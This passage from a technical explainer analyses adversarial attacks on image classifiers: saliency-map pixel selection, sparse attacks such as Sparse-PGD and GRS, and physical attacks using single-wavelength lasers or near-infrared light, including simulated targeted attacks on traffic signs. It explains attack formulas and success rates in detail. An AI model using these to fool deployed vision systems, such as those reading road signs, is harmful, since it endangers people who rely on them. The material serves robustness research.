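Here $F_j$ is the score of class $j$, $\alpha_i$ is the effect of brightening pixel $i$ on the target's score, and $\beta_i$ is its effect on the sum of the other scores. Papernot and colleagues computed the table by working forward through the layers, but two backward passes also give $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for every pixel, since $\beta$ is the gradient of a single sum.

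The saliency map combines the two numbers into one score per pixel:

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \alpha_i < 0 \text{ or } \beta_i > 0 \\ \alpha_i\,|\beta_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the first map, a pixel gets a high score if brightening it raises the classifier's output for the target class and lowers the combined output for the other classes. A second map reverses both conditions to find pixels to darken. A laser can only brighten pixels, so it can use only the first map. The Wavelength-Specific Map Attack, a method for light of one wavelength, has the same limit.

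The choice of scores affects the map. If the scores were probabilities, which add up to 1, $\beta_i$ would always equal $-\alpha_i$ and the map would be $\alpha_i^2$ wherever $\alpha_i$ is positive. Papernot and colleagues instead used the ten values just before the softmax, because the softmax produced extreme derivatives. With those values, the two conditions are independent.

### One map worked by hand

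Suppose a greyscale image has four pixels that the attacker may brighten, the network sorts images into three classes, and the target class is "bullfrog". The derivatives in this example are invented.

| Pixel | Bullfrog ($\alpha$) | Tench | Coho | Tench + coho ($\beta$) | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
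| D | −0.5 | −4.0 | −2.0 | −6.0 | 0 |

C scores highest. B scores zero because it also raises the other classes, and D scores zero because it slightly lowers "bullfrog", although it lowers "tench" more than any other pixel does.

Papernot and colleagues found that very few single pixels meet both conditions, so their attack picks pixels in pairs. It adds up the two $\alpha$ values and the two $\beta$ values, applies the same conditions to the sums, and multiplies the two sums. A and C score $3.0 \times 4.0 = 12.0$. B and D score $2.5 \times 5.0 = 12.5$, the highest of the six pairs. Neither B nor D met both conditions individually, but each makes up for the other's flaw when their values are added.

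This choice is a rule of thumb. If tench is the only class likely to outscore bullfrog, the attacker wants to close the gap between their scores as fast as possible. Brightening A and C closes it at a rate of 8.5, while brightening B and D closes it at a rate of 6.0. The map ranks B and D higher because it also counts the drop in the coho score, even though coho may never have been a likely prediction. It also doesn't account for how much further a pixel can be brightened, so a pixel at 0.95 can score as highly as an equally sensitive one at 0.

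### The greedy loop and its results

After choosing a pair, the attack sets both pixels to 1, permanently removes them from the list of candidates, and computes the derivatives again for the altered image. It stops when the network outputs the target label, when it reaches the step limit, or when no candidates are left. Papernot and colleagues allowed changes to 14.5% of the pixels, which is 56 steps, or 112 pixels.

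They tested the attack on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, with a network based on LeNet, an early convolutional design. They aimed each of 30,000 images at all nine wrong digits, making 270,000 attempts. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of them, and successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of the 784. The hardest digits to reach were "1" and "7", while "0", "8" and "9" were easy.

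People could usually still read the altered digits. Papernot and colleagues showed images to participants recruited online, who named the correct digit 95.3% of the time for unaltered images and about 90% of the time when up to 14.29% of the pixels had changed. When more pixels had changed, accuracy dropped to 71%.

Brightening worked much better than darkening, which succeeded in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. Papernot and colleagues suggest that removing pixels removes information the network needs to make a confident decision. The black background probably matters too, because most of its pixels can be made brighter. The success of brightening is encouraging for an attacker with a laser, though a bright photograph would leave less room to add light.

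The 97% figure comes from one small, undefended network and greyscale images whose pixels are nearly all black or white. Papernot and colleagues saw no reason why larger networks should resist the attack, but they did not test any. The search over pairs also takes far more computation on larger images. The digits have 306,936 possible pairs of pixels, while a colour image with 150,528 values has about 11 billion pairs to compare at every step.

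### Why a full-strength change defeats the prediction

The saliency map uses gradients at the current image to select pixels to turn fully white. The larger the change to a pixel, the less accurately the gradient predicts its effect. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), a study of sparse attacks, bounds this prediction error.

Let $g_i$ be the margin's gradient at pixel $i$, with one entry per colour, and let $v$ be the change to that pixel. The gradient predicts that the margin will change by $g_i^\top v$. The true change, $\Delta m$, is the sum of the slopes along the whole way from the old value to the new one:

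$$\Delta m = \int_0^1 \nabla_i m(x + t v)^\top v \; dt$$

where $x + tv$ is the image with the fraction $t$ of the change made. Suppose the gradient at this pixel changes by at most $\lambda_i$ per unit of distance, a measure of how strongly the margin curves. Then at the fraction $t$ it differs from $g_i$ by at most $\lambda_i t \|v\|_2$, and adding up these differences gives

$$\left|\Delta m - g_i^\top v\right| \le \int_0^1 \lambda_i\, t\, \|v\|_2^2 \; dt = \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|_2^2}{2} \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

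$C$ is the number of colour values in a pixel, normally three, and none of them can change by more than 1.

The predicted effect shrinks in proportion to the change, while the bound on the error shrinks with the square of the change. For a greyscale pixel with a slope of $-2$ and $\lambda_i = 6$, a change of 0.007 gives a predicted fall in the margin of 0.014, with an error of at most 0.00015. A change of 1 gives a predicted fall of 2, with an error of up to 3, so the margin could even rise by 1.

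The same argument works for a whole perturbation if $\lambda$ describes the gradient of the whole image. The faint shift across an image and the seven bright points in the earlier comparison had nearly the same Euclidean length, so with $\lambda = 1$ the errors could reach 3.7 for the shift and 3.5 for the points. But at an average gradient of 0.01 per value, the predicted effect of the shift is 10.5, while the effect already calculated for the points is 0.07. The gradient therefore gives a useful estimate of the shift's effect but almost no information about the effect of the points.

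The three-input network gives a simple example of such an error. To lower its margin as much as possible, the attacker would take red from 0.6 to 0, green from 0.4 to 1 and blue from 0.2 to 1. The gradient predicts a fall of 4.4, but the margin falls by only 3.4, because the fish unit switches off partway through the change.

A ReLU network has sudden bends like this one instead of smooth curves, so the bound applies only loosely, and nobody has calculated $\lambda_i$ for the networks in the study. The researchers measured the error directly. They ran a sparse search on 12 CIFAR-10 networks and five ImageNet networks and paused it before step 1,000. For 64 images that each network still classified correctly, they compared the predicted and actual effects of a full-strength change to each unused pixel.

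The correlation between the two was weak, ranging from 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks and from $-0.21$ to 0.04 on the ImageNet networks. The next table gives the average change in the margin for the 0.1% of unused pixels with the largest predicted effect, on four networks trained to resist attacks. A negative number is good for the attacker.

| Network | Predicted | True |
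|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | −0.079 | +0.053 |
| PreAct ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | −0.564 | −0.110 |

On the CIFAR-10 networks, changing the most promising pixels helped the attacker, but far less than predicted. On the ImageNet networks, changing them hurt the attacker more than changing ordinary pixels did. In the ImageNet networks, the pixels with the largest gradients are also the ones where the margin curves most.

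These were difficult images that had withstood hundreds of steps, and the gradient was a better guide early in the attack. On the nine resistant CIFAR-10 networks, swaps chosen with its help succeeded 2.9 to 10.8 times as often as random ones before step 100, and 2.1 to 4.6 times as often before step 1,000. But the lowest correlation among the ImageNet networks, $-0.21$, was on the ordinary ResNet-50, the network in the study most like the one that probably labelled the tench. If an attacker places laser points only where the gradient is largest, some of them will probably do nothing or help the correct class.

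### What later attacks take from the gradient

Ordinary projected gradient descent works poorly when only a limited number of pixels may change. If the limit is 20, averaging two permitted perturbations with no pixels in common gives one that can change 40, so the attack cannot move smoothly from one set of pixels to another without breaking the limit. Later attacks get around this in different ways, and some rely on the gradient much more than others.

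Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, use the gradient for everything. Their attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest number of changed colour values that produces a wrong label. That number has no useful slope, so they replace it with a smooth substitute:

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A change of 1 counts as 0.999, a change of 0.1 as 0.91, and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The program divides this sum by the number of values in the image, adds the result to a loss based on the margin, and takes gradient steps to lower the total. These steps alone would leave tiny changes all over the image, so after each one the program cancels every change below a threshold. It raises the threshold while the label is wrong and lowers it while the label is right.

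To fool an undefended ResNet-18 for ImageNet, σ-zero needed to change a median of five of the 150,528 colour values in an image. It also beat fixed-budget attacks in 17 of 18 comparisons by Cinà and colleagues, who counted colour values for every attack.

*Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) fixes the number of changed pixels at $k$ and splits the perturbation into two parts, $\delta = p \odot m$. The mask $m$ is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 for the rest, and $p$ holds the change each pixel would receive if chosen. The program updates $p$ with sign steps, as in ordinary PGD. To choose the mask, it keeps a score for every pixel and raises it according to the pixel's predicted effect on the loss, which is the gradient multiplied by the pixel's current entry in $p$. The $k$ pixels with the highest scores form the mask. Small changes in the scores often leave the same pixels on top, so the program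 draws new random scores if the mask has stayed the same for three steps and the attack is still failing.

Sparse-PGD has two versions. One updates the values of only the chosen pixels, while the other updates all of them, so that an unused pixel already has a good value if the mask later includes it. Zhong and Liu found that several improvements from Auto-PGD, including the adaptive step size, momentum and the divided margin, did not help Sparse-PGD.

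*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a black-box attack that searches at random, without using the gradient. It swaps some of the changed pixels for others chosen at random, sets each colour value of the new pixels to 0 or 1 at random, and keeps the result only if the loss improves. Croce and colleagues report that it outperformed every white-box attack they compared it with, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks.

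Four years later, Zhong and Liu found the two attacks more evenly matched on CIFAR-10 when 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels could change. Sparse-RS was stronger on all four networks trained to resist small changes to every pixel. Sparse-PGD was stronger on all four trained to resist changes of limited Euclidean length, and on both trained to resist changes with a limited sum. Both attacks fooled an ordinary network on every image. Because neither attack is reliably the best, Zhong and Liu combined Sparse-RS and the two versions of Sparse-PGD into sparse-AutoAttack, which runs each for up to 10,000 steps and succeeds if any of them does.

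### Propose with the gradient, decide with the loss

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* treats all of these attacks as searches that repeatedly propose a change and decide whether to keep it. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and keeps every one, while Sparse-RS proposes changes at random and keeps only improvements. The researchers calculate how much it helps to keep only improvements when the gradient is useless. In their invented example, 50 of 1,024 pixels are helpful, and an attacker may change 20 pixels, of which 10 must be helpful. An attack that keeps every proposal succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps, while one that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

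From their measurements, the researchers draw five rules for a new attack, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS):

1. Keep a change only if the true loss improves. When they dropped this rule, between 9 and 29 percentage points more images survived the attack.
2. Choose new pixels loosely by predicted effect. GRS draws them at random with odds proportional to $e^{z/T}$, where $z$ is the pixel's predicted effect in standard deviations above the average and $T$ is 4.
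3. Choose which pixels to give up more strictly, with $T = 1$. The predicted cost of removing a pixel had a rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.65 with the true cost on the ImageNet networks, far better than the predictions for new pixels.
4. Take the values of a new pixel from the signs of the gradient and go straight to full strength. Each colour value becomes 0 or 1, which gives eight combinations, and on the ImageNet networks the signs picked the best one in 15% to 23% of cases, against 12.5% for guessing.
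5. Do not propose the same pixel again until the search has accepted a change, because the gradient stays the same until then.

The second rule depends heavily on $T$. Suppose one pixel in an ImageNet picture has a predicted effect 30 standard deviations above the average. With $T = 2$, the search is about 3.3 million times as likely to propose that pixel as an average one, so it would propose almost nothing else. With $T = 4$, the ratio is about 1,800, and the pixel accounts for only a few per cent of the proposals. Such extreme pixels are common on the robust ImageNet networks, and their predicted effects are the least reliable.

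The researchers compared GRS with sparse-AutoAttack in 18 settings, 13 on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. The table shows the share of images still correctly classified after 10,000 steps in six of these settings. The Sparse-PGD column gives the result from the better of its two versions.

| Network | Pixels | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | σ-zero | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
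| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 26.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with a limit on the largest change | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 23.3% | 6.3% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with a limit on Euclidean length | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 85.8% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, ordinary training | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
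| ImageNet XCiT, trained with a limit on the largest change | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 37.2% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS beat sparse-AutoAttack or came within one percentage point of it in 17 settings. It was better by a statistically significant margin in eight settings and worse by one in a single setting, the third row of the table. GRS also needs less computation. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, while sparse-AutoAttack uses up to 70,000.

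An evaluator would still do better to run both GRS and sparse-AutoAttack. Over all the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS fooled the network on 455 images where sparse-AutoAttack failed, but failed on 263 where sparse-AutoAttack succeeded. The inventors of GRS ran the comparison themselves, and they chose some of the attack's settings by trying variants on two of the five ImageNet networks. They tried these variants on separate images, and the gains carried over to the other three networks, though the gain on the ordinary ResNet-50 was not statistically significant.

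The poor results for σ-zero in this table are hard to compare with its earlier wins. It is designed to change as few colour values as possible, so its objective does not favour changing the other two values of a pixel it has already altered. A budget in pixels doesn't count those extra changes, and the other attacks make them.

On the network trained against Sparse-PGD, the effects predicted from the gradient correlated negatively with the true effects. The network was less resistant to attacks that check the loss than to Sparse-PGD, which left 80.5% of images correctly classified. GRS beat the random search by 3.4 points on this network, although nothing in the measurements suggests that the gradient should have helped. The researchers do not explain this.

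For the tench, the fifth row is the most relevant. Changing 50 pixels, or 0.1% of an ImageNet picture, left an ordinary network right on about 3% of the images. With 20 pixels, GRS left accuracy at 17.2%. Few-pixel attacks on undefended ImageNet networks therefore succeed routinely, as long as the attacker accepts any wrong label and can give each pixel any colour, which Marcinkevage's single-wavelength laser could not do.

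### When each change has a limit too

A real light source also has limited brightness. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much attackers lose if they can't make large changes to any single colour value. They limited the sum of all the changes, but not how many values could change, and then also capped the change to each value.

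On ordinary networks, capping the size of each change reduced the attacks' success only slightly. In all 18 combinations of attack, network and image collection, some cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, one attack succeeded on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. The attack compensated for the smaller changes by altering more values. Among perturbations with the same total, the typical largest change fell from 0.457 to 0.016, while the effective number of changed values rose from about 215 to 1,770.

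The program has to stay within the cap throughout the search. When Shirian and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network without a cap and then cut the changes down to 16/255, the attack succeeded on 46.7% of images. When they applied the cap during the search, it succeeded on 92.2%, because it could use the rest of the total elsewhere in the image.

On one ImageNet network, a transformer, the capped attack succeeded 67.3% of the time and the uncapped attack 63.5%. A cap cannot make the best possible attack stronger, because every perturbation it allows is also allowed without it. Shirian and colleagues attribute such results to searches that stop before finding the best solution. This explanation fits the bound above, because large changes are harder to predict from the gradient. Results varied more on networks trained to resist attacks. On two of them, one attack lost more than 5% of its success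 under every cap tested.

If an attacker can use only a few laser points, dimming them weakens the attack. In the ResNet-50 test, the total budget was 20, so an attacker limited to 4/255 per value could spread it over 1,275 values or more. An attacker with 50 pixels has only 150 values, and under the same cap their changes add up to at most 2.4. By the linear estimate, an attacker who halves the brightness must find twice as many equally sensitive places to get the same effect. Halving a change does make its effect somewhat more predictable, because the largest possible error in the prediction falls to a quarter.

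## What changes when the added light has one wavelength?

The few-pixel attacks could set each changed pixel to whatever red, green and blue values worked best. A laser adds red, green and blue in the same proportions wherever it falls, and it can only increase their values.

"Monochromatic" can mean either light of a single wavelength, which a colour camera may record in all three of its channels, or a picture with only one channel, such as a greyscale photograph or the output of a thermal camera. Marcinkevage uses the word for the attacks that succeeded in simulation but does not define it. The first meaning is much more likely because the perturbation consisted of laser points, though a program could have imitated the laser crudely by changing a single colour channel. With single-wavelength light, each pixel has three values, and the attacker can only raise them, and only together. In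 a single-channel picture, each pixel has one value, and an attacker who edits the file can raise or lower it.

### One brightness per pixel

A colour camera measures light through red, green and blue filters. The filters overlap, so light of one wavelength usually registers in more than one channel. Let $c = (c_R, c_G, c_B)$ be the camera response, the values that the camera records for light of this wavelength at a brightness of 1. If the attacker adds light of brightness $a_i$ to pixel $i$, the pixel becomes

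$$x_i' = \min\left(1,\; x_i + a_i c\right), \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

where the minimum applies to each colour separately. The laser and the camera fix $c$, and the attacker chooses only the brightnesses. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels then offers 50,176 numbers to choose instead of 150,528, and none of them can be negative.

By the chain rule, the margin changes with the brightness at a rate of $g_i \cdot c$, where $g_i$ holds the three entries of the margin gradient at that pixel. The useful score of a pixel is therefore

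$$s_i = -\,g_i \cdot c = -(g_R c_R + g_G c_G + g_B c_B)$$

Adding light of small brightness $a_i$ to pixel $i$ lowers the correct class's margin by about $a_i s_i$. If the score $s_i$ is negative, the light raises the margin instead, so the attacker should not add any to that pixel.

Computing the score takes one ordinary backward pass. The programmer can treat the equation for $x_i'$ as an extra layer in front of the network, as Fink and colleagues did with the rescaling of their sensor readings, and carry the gradient one stage further, from the pixel values to the brightnesses. The standard attacks then need little change. With a limit $A$ on the brightness, the fast gradient sign method would light every pixel with a positive score at brightness $A$ and leave the rest dark. Projected gradient descent would repeat

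$$a \leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}_{[0,\,A]}\left(a + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(s)\right)$$

with new scores at each step. An attack limited to a few points would start with the highest scores. The poster's "monochromatic implementations" may have worked in one of these ways, but Marcinkevage gives no formula.

The equation holds only if a recorded value rises in proportion to the light. Ordinary image files store values on a curve, roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2, which spreads out the dark tones. Adding a tenth of the full light level raises a stored value of 0.2 to about 0.39, but a stored value of 0.8 only to about 0.86. The same laser therefore changes dark pixels more than bright ones, and a simulation that adds a fixed amount to every stored value does not reproduce this difference. An attacker can correct the score by multiplying each colour's term by the slope of the curve at that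 pixel.

### Which laser turns the fish into a frog?

In the three-input network, the pixel $(0.6, 0.4, 0.2)$ had a margin of 0.4 in favour of "fish" and a margin gradient of $(3, -3, -1)$. The best unrestricted attack lowered red and raised green and blue. A laser can only add light, so it can't lower red, and its effect on the margin depends on its colour.

| Light | Response $c$ | Score | Brightness needed for "frog" |
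|---|---|---|---|
| Red channel only | (1, 0, 0) | −3 | never enough |
| Green channel only | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | above 0.133 |
| Blue channel only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | above 0.4 |
| Mostly green | (0.1, 1.0, 0.2) | 2.9 | above 0.138 |
| Mostly red | (1.0, 0.1, 0) | −2.7 | above 5.33 |

Red light raises the fish logit and lowers the frog logit, so the label is still "fish" even at the top of the red range, with a margin of 1.6. The mostly green laser is the more realistic one, because a real camera would record some of a green laser's light as red and blue. The red part works against the attacker and the blue part helps a little. At a brightness of 0.14, the pixel becomes $(0.614, 0.540, 0.228)$, the fish logit is 0.688 and the frog logit is 0.694, so the label changes.

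In the last row, the score is negative but the attack eventually works because the red channel saturates. A recorded value cannot rise above 1, and the mostly red laser brings the red channel to that limit at a brightness of 0.4. By then the margin has grown from 0.4 to 1.48. After that, extra light registers only in the green channel, where the laser is a tenth as strong as in the red, and the margin falls by 0.3 for each further unit of brightness. It reaches zero at a brightness of 5.33.

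So the score describes only the effect of the first bit of light, and a strong laser can behave quite differently. Extra power can also weaken an attack. The mostly green laser saturates the green channel at a brightness of 0.6, where the margin is −1.34. More light raises only red and blue, and the margin goes back up to −1.0 as the pixel turns white, though the label is still "frog".

To allow for saturation, the attacker can cap each colour's change at the room left in that channel. The estimated change in the margin is then

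$$\Delta m \approx \sum_k g_k \min\left(a\,c_k,\; 1 - x_k\right)$$

where $k$ runs over red, green and blue. For a pixel that is already white, every term is zero whatever the score. For the others the attacker can try several brightnesses and keep the best one. Once every channel that the laser reaches is full, clipping also removes the gradient, as described earlier, and an attack that has overshot gets no signal to turn the light down.

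Even without saturation, the brightness estimated from the score can be far off. At the pixel $(0.4, 0.1, 0.1)$, where the frog unit starts switched off, the margin is 0.7 and the mostly green laser has a score of 0.8, so the estimated brightness needed to change the label is 0.875. But the frog unit switches on at a brightness of about 0.05, which raises the score to 2.9, and the label changes at a brightness of 0.276. An attacker who relied on the estimate would have used about three times as much light as necessary or given up on the pixel.

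### How much of the attack is left?

On the original pixel, light in the green channel alone has 43% of the effect of an unrestricted attack with the same largest change. Blue light has 14% of the effect, and red light has none. We can estimate a general figure for whole images if we assume that the gradient's entries are as often positive as negative, that they have the same typical size in all three channels, and that the light registers in only one channel.

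With $n$ pixels, an average absolute gradient of $\bar g$ and a largest change of $\epsilon$, an unrestricted attacker can shift the margin by $3n\epsilon\bar g$. The laser reaches a third of the colour values. In half of those, brightening helps the correct class, so the attacker leaves them alone. The shift is

$$\frac{n}{2}\,\epsilon\,\bar g = \frac{1}{6}\cdot 3n\epsilon\bar g$$

or one sixth of the unrestricted effect. For a fixed Euclidean length, the best shift is the length of the perturbation times the length of the usable part of the gradient. One sixth of the squared entries remain usable, so that part is $1/\sqrt{6}$ as long as the whole gradient, and about 41% of the effect is left. The attacker can get the old effect back with a largest change six times as big, or a perturbation about 2.4 times as long.

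This result comes from a calculation, not an experiment. It holds only to first order, for changes small enough that the gradient stays the same and no pixel saturates, and it assumes that the light reaches only one colour channel. If the light reaches several channels, the result depends on whether the gradients of a pixel's three colours tend to agree. The next table gives the share of the effect that remains in two extreme cases, one where a pixel's three gradient entries are unrelated and follow a bell curve, and one where they are identical.

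| Light | Fixed largest change, unrelated | Fixed largest change, identical | Fixed length, unrelated | Fixed length, identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 17% | 17% | 41% | 41% |
| Response (0.1, 1.0, 0.2) | 17% | 22% | 41% | 52% |
| White light (1, 1, 1) | 29% | 50% | 41% | 71% |

If a network responds mainly to brightness, the gradient's entries for the three colour channels will be similar, and light that spreads over the channels loses less of the attack's effect. If the network responds to colour contrasts, such as red minus green, the entries for those two colours will have opposite signs. White light then has almost no effect, and a laser that registers in one channel works better.

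The sixfold loss matters less when the attacker can change every pixel. At the invented average gradient of 0.01 used earlier, an unrestricted attacker needed to change each value by about 0.8/255 to close the gap between tench and coho, and by about 1.3/255 to close the gap of 7.5 to bullfrog. With light in one channel, the changes needed are 5/255 and 7.6/255, which are still faint. However, the attacker would have to add that light to half the pixels in the image, chosen by the sign of each pixel's gradient, which requires a much finer pattern than a handful of points.

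An attacker who changes only a few points can choose the best ones, which recovers some of the loss. Suppose the pixels are mid-grey, their gradients follow a bell curve, and both attackers change the best 0.1% of pixels as much as they can. The unrestricted attacker can push all three colours up or down by 0.5, while the laser can only push one colour up by 0.5. The predicted effect of the laser is then about half that of the unrestricted attack, instead of a sixth, because among 50,176 pixels there are always some where the one change the laser can make has a large predicted effect. But on the ImageNet networks discussed earlier, the gradient was least reliable for the pixels with the largest predicted effects.

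### A saliency map for one laser

The score depends on $c$, so the best places for a red laser and a green laser differ, even on the same photograph. An example with four invented pixels shows how much they differ.

| Pixel | Margin gradient (red, green, blue) | Sum of sizes | Score, mostly red laser | Score, mostly green laser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, 1, 0) | 5 | 3.9 | −0.6 |
| B | (1, −3, −1) | 5 | −0.7 | 3.1 |
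| C | (−1, −1, −1) | 3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| D | (3, 3, 2) | 8 | −3.3 | −3.7 |

The red laser works best at A and the green laser at B, and swapping them would strengthen the correct class. C is the second-best point for both. A map that ignored colour and sign would rank D first, although both lasers weaken the attack there.

*Laser-based holography for projecting adversarial perturbations to attack image classifiers*, from Hodes and Kane's group at Penn State, uses this dependence in the Wavelength-Specific Map Attack (WSMA). WSMA extends the saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues by choosing where to put the perturbation according to the laser's wavelength, and by allowing any gradient-based attribution map, which uses gradients to score how much each part of an image contributes to the result. Only the abstract is openly available. In it, the group claims success with sparse perturbations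 under varying conditions but gives no formula, success rate, network or wavelength, so the benefit of matching the map to the laser remains unknown.

The simplest way to build such a map follows from the constraint. Papernot and colleagues' map needs the effect of a pixel on the target class and its effect on all the other classes together. With a laser, the attacker first adds up each effect over the three colours, weighted by the camera response:

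$$A_i = \sum_k c_k \frac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_{ik}}, \qquad B_i = \sum_k c_k \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_{ik}}$$

These sums replace $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ in the original formula, and the same two conditions apply. This is a reconstruction, and the published method may differ. The colour values have to be summed before the conditions are applied, because a pixel can fail them in its red value and still pass once green and blue are included. Applying the old map to each colour value first would discard the pixel.

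The single-wavelength constraint also has the small advantage of shortening the search for inputs to change. The original attack compares pairs of inputs, which *FastJSMA* (2025) says makes it impractical on large datasets. *FastJSMA* instead splits the calculation into one gradient that suppresses the present class and another that excites the target. An attacker with a laser has only one value per pixel to consider instead of three, so a 224 by 224 image has about 1.3 billion pairs rather than 11 billion. The search is about a ninth as long, but still too long to repeat at every step.

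WSMA's second extension covers any gradient-based attribution map, but most of these maps were designed to explain a classification that a network has already made, which is a different task from predicting the effect of added light. One common map multiplies each pixel value by its gradient, so a black pixel scores zero even though it has the most room for added light. Another, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank picture to the real one. It therefore describes images darker than the original, while the attacker wants to know about brighter ones. Coarser heat maps give one value to a whole region and no separate values for each colour, so the camera response cannot be applied to them.

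Averaging gradients can help if the series follows the change the laser makes. For a single pixel, the average gradient between its present value and its value under the laser, multiplied by the change, gives the exact effect on the margin, as in the integral for full-strength changes. But every candidate pixel needs its own series of passes through the network, so it is easier to light the pixel in the simulation and compute the new margin.

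### Simulated beams without gradients

Success rates for simulated single-wavelength light come from attacks that do not use gradients. In *Adversarial Laser Beam*, Duan, Mao and colleagues (2021) drew a straight beam across ImageNet photographs. A public formula converts the beam's wavelength, from 380 to 750 nanometres, into red, green and blue values. The program adds this colour along the beam, weakens it with distance, and clips the result to the valid range. The constraint is the same as before, except that the lit pixels must lie on a line.

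The attacker sees only the classifier's confidence. The search makes a random change to the beam's wavelength, angle, position, width or intensity and keeps it if the confidence in the correct class doesn't rise. On 1,000 photographs that a ResNet50 had classified correctly, the search found a beam that changed the label for 95.1% of them, after an average of 834 queries. The success rate rose from 72.8% with one start to 89.6% with 50. The 95.1% figure assumes that the attacker can choose a new wavelength for every photograph, which gives them more choice than someone with one laser has.

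A separate test kept the beam in one place, at an angle of 45 degrees and 20 pixels wide, and varied only the wavelength.

| Wavelength | Share of 1,000 images misclassified |
|---|---|
| 380 nm | 34.0% |
| 480 nm | 48.0% |
| 580 nm | 58.9% |
| 680 nm | 44.1% |

These figures probably overstate the effect of the light. Duan and colleagues say they collected the images at random, but do not mention removing those the network already got wrong. Their ResNet50 misclassifies about 22% of ImageNet images without a beam. The differences between wavelengths are also hard to interpret. Conversion formulas of this kind usually turn 580 nanometres into yellow, with both red and green near full strength, and 380 nanometres into a dim violet. The yellow beam may have done best because it changed the picture more, and the test cannot distinguish this from a greater vulnerability to yellow itself.

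At 400 nanometres, widening the beam from one pixel to 40 raised the rate only from 30.8% to 47.7%. Both figures probably include some mistakes the classifier would have made without the beam. The beam's position mattered a great deal, and beams through the centre of the picture tended to work best.

The colour of the light also influenced which wrong label the network gave. Duan and colleagues counted the classes whose share of the network's first choices rose most after they added a beam.

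| Wavelength | Class that rose most | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380–470 nm | feather boa | 0.10% | 2.20% |
| 470–560 nm | tennis ball | 0.10% | 2.46% |
| 560–650 nm | rapeseed | 0.13% | 1.94% |
| 650–740 nm | volcano | 0.11% | 2.14% |

Several of these are obviously linked to the colour, such as yellow rapeseed and glowing lava. The same tendency appeared in individual pictures, where the classifier labelled a king snake "corn" under a yellow beam and a loggerhead turtle "jellyfish" under a blue one. A laser of fixed colour therefore makes some target labels easier to reach than others, which the symmetric calculation leaves out. Green light could plausibly favour "bullfrog", but Marcinkevage does not give the colour of the laser.

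### Targeted attacks with one colour

Duan and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) tested whether light of one fixed colour can produce a label chosen in advance. Near-infrared light is invisible to people, but a colour camera without an infrared filter records it, most strongly in the red channel and more weakly in green and blue. Zimmer and colleagues write that this limited range of colours makes adversarial examples harder to find.

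Their simulation computes each colour $k$ of a lit pixel as

$$x_k' = x_k + \rho_k\, x_R$$

where $x_R$ is the pixel's original red value and $\rho_k$ is a factor that they measured for each channel by photographing traffic signs with and without the infrared lamp. The three factors play the part of the camera response. The brightness is no longer free, because it depends on how much red the surface already shows, so a black letter on a sign hardly brightens at all. For a gradient attack, the score of a pixel would be $-x_R\,(g \cdot \rho)$. The factors shrink as the daylight gets stronger, since the camera then records the lamp as a smaller part of the total.

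The attacker chooses only which small squares of the sign to light. In practice, a printed film in front of the lamp shades the other squares. Zimmer and colleagues searched for the pattern at random, keeping a new one only if it improved the margin. The table gives simulated success rates on German traffic signs, with up to 192 of 256 squares shaded. The first three columns of results are for targeted attacks.

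| Daylight (lux) | Speed limit → lowest limit | Speed limit → highest limit | Stop sign → a speed limit | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 95.1% |
| 2,000 | 92.5% | 99.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% |
| 4,000 | 41.1% | 62.7% | 15.1% | 67.9% |
| 5,000 | 4.7% | 10.4% | 1.3% | 28.6% |

In dim light, one colour was enough to produce a chosen label most of the time. The stop sign was the hardest to change, probably because it looks so different from a speed limit sign. As daylight increased and the lamp could add less, the success rates of the targeted attacks dropped sharply before that of the untargeted one. At 4,000 lux, the untargeted attack still caused more than two thirds of the signs to be mislabelled, but only 15% of the stop signs could be made to classify as a speed limit.

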